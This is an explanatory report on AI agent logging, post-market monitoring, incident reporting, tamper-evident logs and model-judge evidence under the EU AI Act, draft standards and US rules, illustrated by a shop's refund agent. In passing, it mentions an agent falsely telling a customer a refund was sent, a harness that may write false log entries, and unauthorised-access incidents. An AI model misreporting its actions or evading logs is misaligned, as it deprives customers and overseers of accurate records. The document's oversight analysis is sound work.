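The Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk systems. Under the amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke marked up in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. Or it can have a purpose listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants, grading students, deciding on public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, or assessing asylum applications.

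Handling refunds is not on the list, so the shop's agent is not high-risk. It would be if the shop also used it to assess customers' creditworthiness when deciding who may pay in instalments. A model judge used in the shop's monitoring would also be high-risk if it scored human support staff for their appraisals, because Annex III covers systems that evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

A system with a listed purpose can fall outside the class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment before launch and show it to the authorities on request. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption.

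The logging duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. An amending law of 8 July 2026, which EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists as in force, postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties start |
|---|---|
| Purposes listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing the articles on monitoring after sale and on incidents. But those articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems do not apply until the new dates, so the duties should have no practical effect before then.

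Agents already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Under the Act's recitals, a significant change is equivalent to a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Replacing the model behind an agent could qualify, but a minor update might not.

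### What the log must contain and who keeps it

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow events to be recorded automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the log must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and it must support monitoring by both the provider and the organisation that uses the system. The level of traceability must suit the system's purpose.

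Article 12 specifies the contents of the log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article does not list any fields for a credit agent, including the model version, tool-call arguments or human approvals. Zhao and colleagues point out that it also does not specify which records would settle a given claim about the system.

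Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has somebody develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A shop that rents a finished credit agent is only a deployer, but if it builds its own, it is also a provider. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, and Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the same of deployers. Each has to keep only the logs under its control, so if a vendor hosts the agent and stores its traces, most of this duty falls on the vendor.

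Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Data protection law may require them to erase some content sooner.

Keeping logs for six months can be too short. Anthropic found the fourth of its unauthorised-access incidents seven months after it happened, by which time a company that deleted its logs after six months would have had no logs of the incident. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documents describing the system for 10 years after the system goes on the market. An authority investigating a three-year-old complaint might therefore be able to read how the agent should have worked but find no record of what it did.

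Articles 19 and 26(6) also cover only logs that the system itself generates. Neither article requires anyone to keep the records from other systems that can expose a false or incomplete log, such as the card processor's ledger or the model company's copy of the calls. Accounting rules usually preserve payment records, but a model company may delete its copy of the calls within weeks.

### Monitoring after sale

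Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The analysis must show whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including Article 15's requirement that it perform consistently. Where relevant, the analysis must also cover interactions with other AI systems, which matters for an agent that delegates work to other agents.

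The provider must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If it declared a 1% error rate for its credit agent, its staff could check this by reviewing a random sample of recent runs. Article 72 leaves the method to the provider.

Deployers must monitor the system on the basis of those instructions. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

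Providers must monitor their systems according to a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for this plan by February 2026. The amendment instead requires it to issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Providers of systems listed in Annex III may therefore get the template only three months before their duties begin.

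### Reporting serious incidents

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A late $64 refund is none of these, but a credit agent that rejected applicants because of their ethnicity could breach fundamental rights.

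Under Article 73, the provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have done so. There is also a final deadline, which runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
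| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete. It normally goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. If one company made both the system and the model it uses, the report usually goes to the Commission's AI Office instead, with exceptions for areas such as finance and critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

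The deadline runs from awareness, so it does not penalise slow detection. If such a 15-day limit had applied to the false police tip, Anthropic would probably have met it, despite taking about ten weeks to find the tip. Article 73 also leaves open whether an unread alarm counts as awareness. When failures are rare, most flags are false alarms, so a flag alone is weak evidence that anyone knew of a failure. Even so, an operator that left its alarms unread would struggle to argue that it was unaware.

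A provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. A provider that wants to fix its agent immediately should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version, including its prompts and settings. The Commission was due to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025 and published a draft for consultation that September.

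### Tamper evidence, baselines and judges

None of these articles requires a tamper-evident log, a behavioural baseline or a model judge. The closest provisions concern other things or leave the method open:

| Method | Closest provision | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Annex IV requires signed and dated test logs and test reports | It concerns the provider's tests, not logs of live runs |
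| Tamper-evident log | Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance | It does not mention the log, or changes by the log's owner |
| Baseline | Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance | It does not prescribe a comparison with past runs |
| Model judge | Article 72 requires the provider to analyse data on performance | It does not specify who or what does the analysis |

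The Act refers to something like a baseline in its list of exemptions from the high-risk class, which includes systems that detect "deviations from prior decision-making patterns". Such a system may be exempt if it does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act is less strict than some vendors suggest. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12* presents "immutable audit traces", hash chains and signatures as its product's answer to the article. Racioppi, describing his gateway, calls demonstrable completeness and integrity the "decisive property" under Article 12. The website Agent Liability EU states that Article 12 logs must allow somebody to verify the system's compliance afterwards. Article 12 does not include any of these features, though they may be useful.

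A lawyer could still argue that a log does not provide "appropriate" traceability if its owner can rewrite it without detection. The argument is strongest for a system whose decisions people are likely to contest, such as one that assesses asylum claims. But this is an interpretation of a general standard, and a vendor should present it as one.

Operators also have a practical reason to protect the log. Authorities can fine them for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and an operator accused of this would want to show that nobody had edited its records. A provider can also make stronger monitoring compulsory for its customers, because deployers must follow the instructions for use. If those instructions call for a weekly comparison with a baseline, the deployer has to carry it out.

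### Standards still in draft

Two technical standards may add detail to Article 12. National standards bodies began formally reviewing the draft of the European one, prEN 18229-1, on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027, according to iTeh Standards. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it as still under development, although a related standard on quality management has already come out.

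The draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has sections on events that indicate a substantial modification and on reassessing which events to log. VDE, a German engineering association, reports that the draft distinguishes internal changes, such as those in the system's performance or data, from external ones, such as different users. Another section is headed "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy". If the final version of that section requires tamper evidence, companies that choose to follow the standard will have to provide it.

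The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft. It describes general logging capabilities and a common information model. The two standards are meant to work together, and Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international one supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the AI Act.

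In 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on the AI Act standards by letting a draft skip the final vote if its review is positive. Comments from the review would then go into the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the logging standard takes this route, objections to its rules on log protection might not affect the first edition.

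Following a published standard gives a company legal protection only once the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that the company complies with the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks whether a standard reflects the law and then submits it for listing. On the current schedule, the Commission would have about six months for these steps before the first duties begin.

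Zhao and colleagues quote an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft on agent identity, in the version current in September 2026, as stating that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". A working group has adopted this draft, unlike Sharif's two individual proposals, but it is still a work in progress. Its "MUST" applies to software that claims to implement the draft and creates no legal duty.

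Such a record would be insufficient even if it were tamper-evident, because the draft's seven minimum fields include the action the agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. For the kettle run, a compliant log could show that the agent requested a refund but omit the amount. The draft is stricter about approvals, since it does not accept a confirmation in the agent's own interface as authorisation.

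In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends monitoring a system's behaviour in production and planning for incidents and changes, but does not require a particular kind of log. Zhao and colleagues examined two newer NIST drafts. The documentation draft covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, so it does not cover the harness or the approval step. The evaluation draft warns that benchmarks often measure proxies, and the same is true of a model judge's score.

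### A rule that does specify protection

Securities brokers in the United States must follow a more specific rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 17a-4, which requires them to keep many types of record for three or six years. Brokers once had to keep electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since a 2022 amendment, they can instead keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when each happened and, if applicable, who made it, and it must let the firm re-create the original record.

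A hash chain alone would not meet this requirement. It can reveal that an employee changed `pending_approval` to `approved`, but it does not preserve the old value, so the firm would also have to store the earlier version. An outsider does not have to hold a checkpoint of the audit trail, so a firm could comply with only its own assurance that the trail is genuine.

The rule applies to the records brokers are required to keep, whatever software produces them. If a broker's agent writes to clients about the firm's business, the firm must keep those messages. It must keep the agent's tool calls only if they fall under one of the listed record types. "Complete" refers to the history of each record, not to whether the agent recorded everything it did.

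### Authenticating a log

In a US federal court, a party that wants to use a log must first authenticate it by producing enough evidence to support a finding that the log is what the party claims. Since 2017, two provisions of the Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed a qualified person to authenticate a log with a written certificate instead of testifying. The other side must receive notice and a fair opportunity to challenge the certificate.

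Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file and verified by digital identification, usually by comparing hashes. If the shop's engineer copied the kettle trace and the two hashes matched, the certificate would establish that the copy was exact, but it would not reveal an edit made before the copy. If the shop had lodged a checkpoint on the evening of the run, the same comparison could show that the trace had not changed since then.

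Neither certificate shows that the contents are true, since the harness may have written a false entry. The committee that drafted the rules explained in its notes that certifying a spreadsheet establishes only that it came from the computer, and the other side can still object that the information is unreliable.

The rule against hearsay will often not exclude such a log either. Hearsay is a statement made by a person outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Federal courts have generally held that output a machine generates by itself is not a person's statement. A supervisor's typed approval is a person's statement, so the shop would need an exception to use it, most likely the one for regular business records. The court can refuse that exception if the way the record was made suggests it is untrustworthy. The customer would not need an exception to use the agent's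 message that $64 was on its way, because she would be offering it to show that the shop made the promise, not that the promise was true.

Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic data, including logs. If it fails to and the lost data cannot be replaced, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the data, the court may presume that the data was unfavourable to the party that lost it. This reduces the incentive to get rid of an incriminating log, but only if someone can show that the log existed and was lost deliberately.

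Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, courts presume that a qualified timestamp shows the correct time and that the data attached to it has not changed since. A 2024 revision extends a similar presumption to the order and integrity of entries in qualified electronic ledgers. The other side can try to rebut these presumptions, which do not cover whether an entry is true.

### A judge's score in court

A model judge's score is closer to an expert's opinion about an event than to a log entry recording it. In US federal courts, expert testimony must pass the reliability test in Federal Rule of Evidence 702. The proposed Rule 707 would apply that test to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would cover the same evidence from a human witness. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

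Rule 707 is not in force. The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and the comment period closed on 16 February 2026. The Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court must approve any such rule, and Congress can block it. On the normal timetable, Rule 707 could take effect on 1 December 2027 at the earliest.

The proposal would matter much more for the judge's score than for the trace. A witness who reported that the payment system returned `pending_approval` would be stating a fact, whereas one who concluded that the agent had misled the customer might be giving an opinion. Besides being helpful to the court, an opinion has to meet three conditions under Rule 702, which would raise these questions about the score:

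| Condition | Question about the judge's score |
|---|---|
| Sufficient facts or data | Did the judge see the payment ledger, or only the harness's trace? |
| Reliable methods | What were its sensitivity and specificity on hand-labelled runs by this agent? |
| Reliable application to the case | Which version and prompt produced the verdict, and does a rerun give the same one? |

The shop could answer the last question only if it had logged the judge's version, prompt and raw reply. An opponent could then rerun the judge, and a different verdict would weaken the evidence. The verdict is most likely to change in close cases.

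Even a well-tested judge may prove little about one run. The shop's better judge flags 90% of bad runs and 5% of good ones, so a flag is 18 times as likely on a bad run as on a good one. Its weight depends on what else the court knows:

| Chance that the run was bad, on the other evidence | After a flag | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% |

The first row could apply to a run chosen at random, and the second to a run that a customer has credibly complained about. The table assumes that the model judge is as accurate on disputed runs as on its test set. A court would have good reason to doubt this, because disputed runs may be unusually hard to judge.

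Suppose the shop's model judge flagged the kettle run within a minute and staff ignored the alert for a month. Even if the customer could not show that the judge was generally reliable, she could still use the flag to show that the shop had received a warning. Operators should therefore expect opponents to ask for their monitoring records, including verdicts that nobody acted on.

### What the shop would have to keep

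The AI Act does not require the shop to keep any of the refund agent's traces, because Articles 12, 19, 26, 72 and 73 do not apply to the agent. Rule 17a-4 does not require it either, because the shop is not a securities broker. Tax and accounting rules will usually require the shop to keep refund records for several years, but those rules concern the payment and not the steps the agent took.

If the shop also used an agent to assess customers' creditworthiness, the Act's duties would apply from 2 December 2027, or later if the agent was already in use and its design had not changed significantly. The minimum periods would be:

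| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that the agent generates automatically | The shop, the agent's vendor or both, depending on who controls them | Six months, or longer if the purpose requires it |
| Technical documentation, including the monitoring plan | The provider: the vendor, or the shop if it built the agent | 10 years after the agent goes on the market or into use |
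| Documentation of the quality management system | The provider | 10 years, as above |
| Judge's verdicts and baselines | The provider, if it uses them for its monitoring | No separate period |
| Logs from an independent gateway, the card processor or the model company | Whoever runs that system | None in Articles 19 or 26 |

The Act requires providers to document their monitoring but does not specify whether the documentation they must keep for 10 years includes each verdict. A cautious provider would at least keep the judge's version and measured error rates, along with the results it used to decide that the agent was compliant.

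The shop can set its own retention period for the refund agent's records, subject to data protection law. The period should be longer than faults usually take to surface and cover the time in which most customers complain. Once a customer disputes a refund, the shop should suspend automatic deletion of that run's records. In the kettle case, it would immediately ask the card processor for its ledger entries, and keep the trace, the supervisor's approval queue, the judge's verdict and the message to the customer until the dispute is over.
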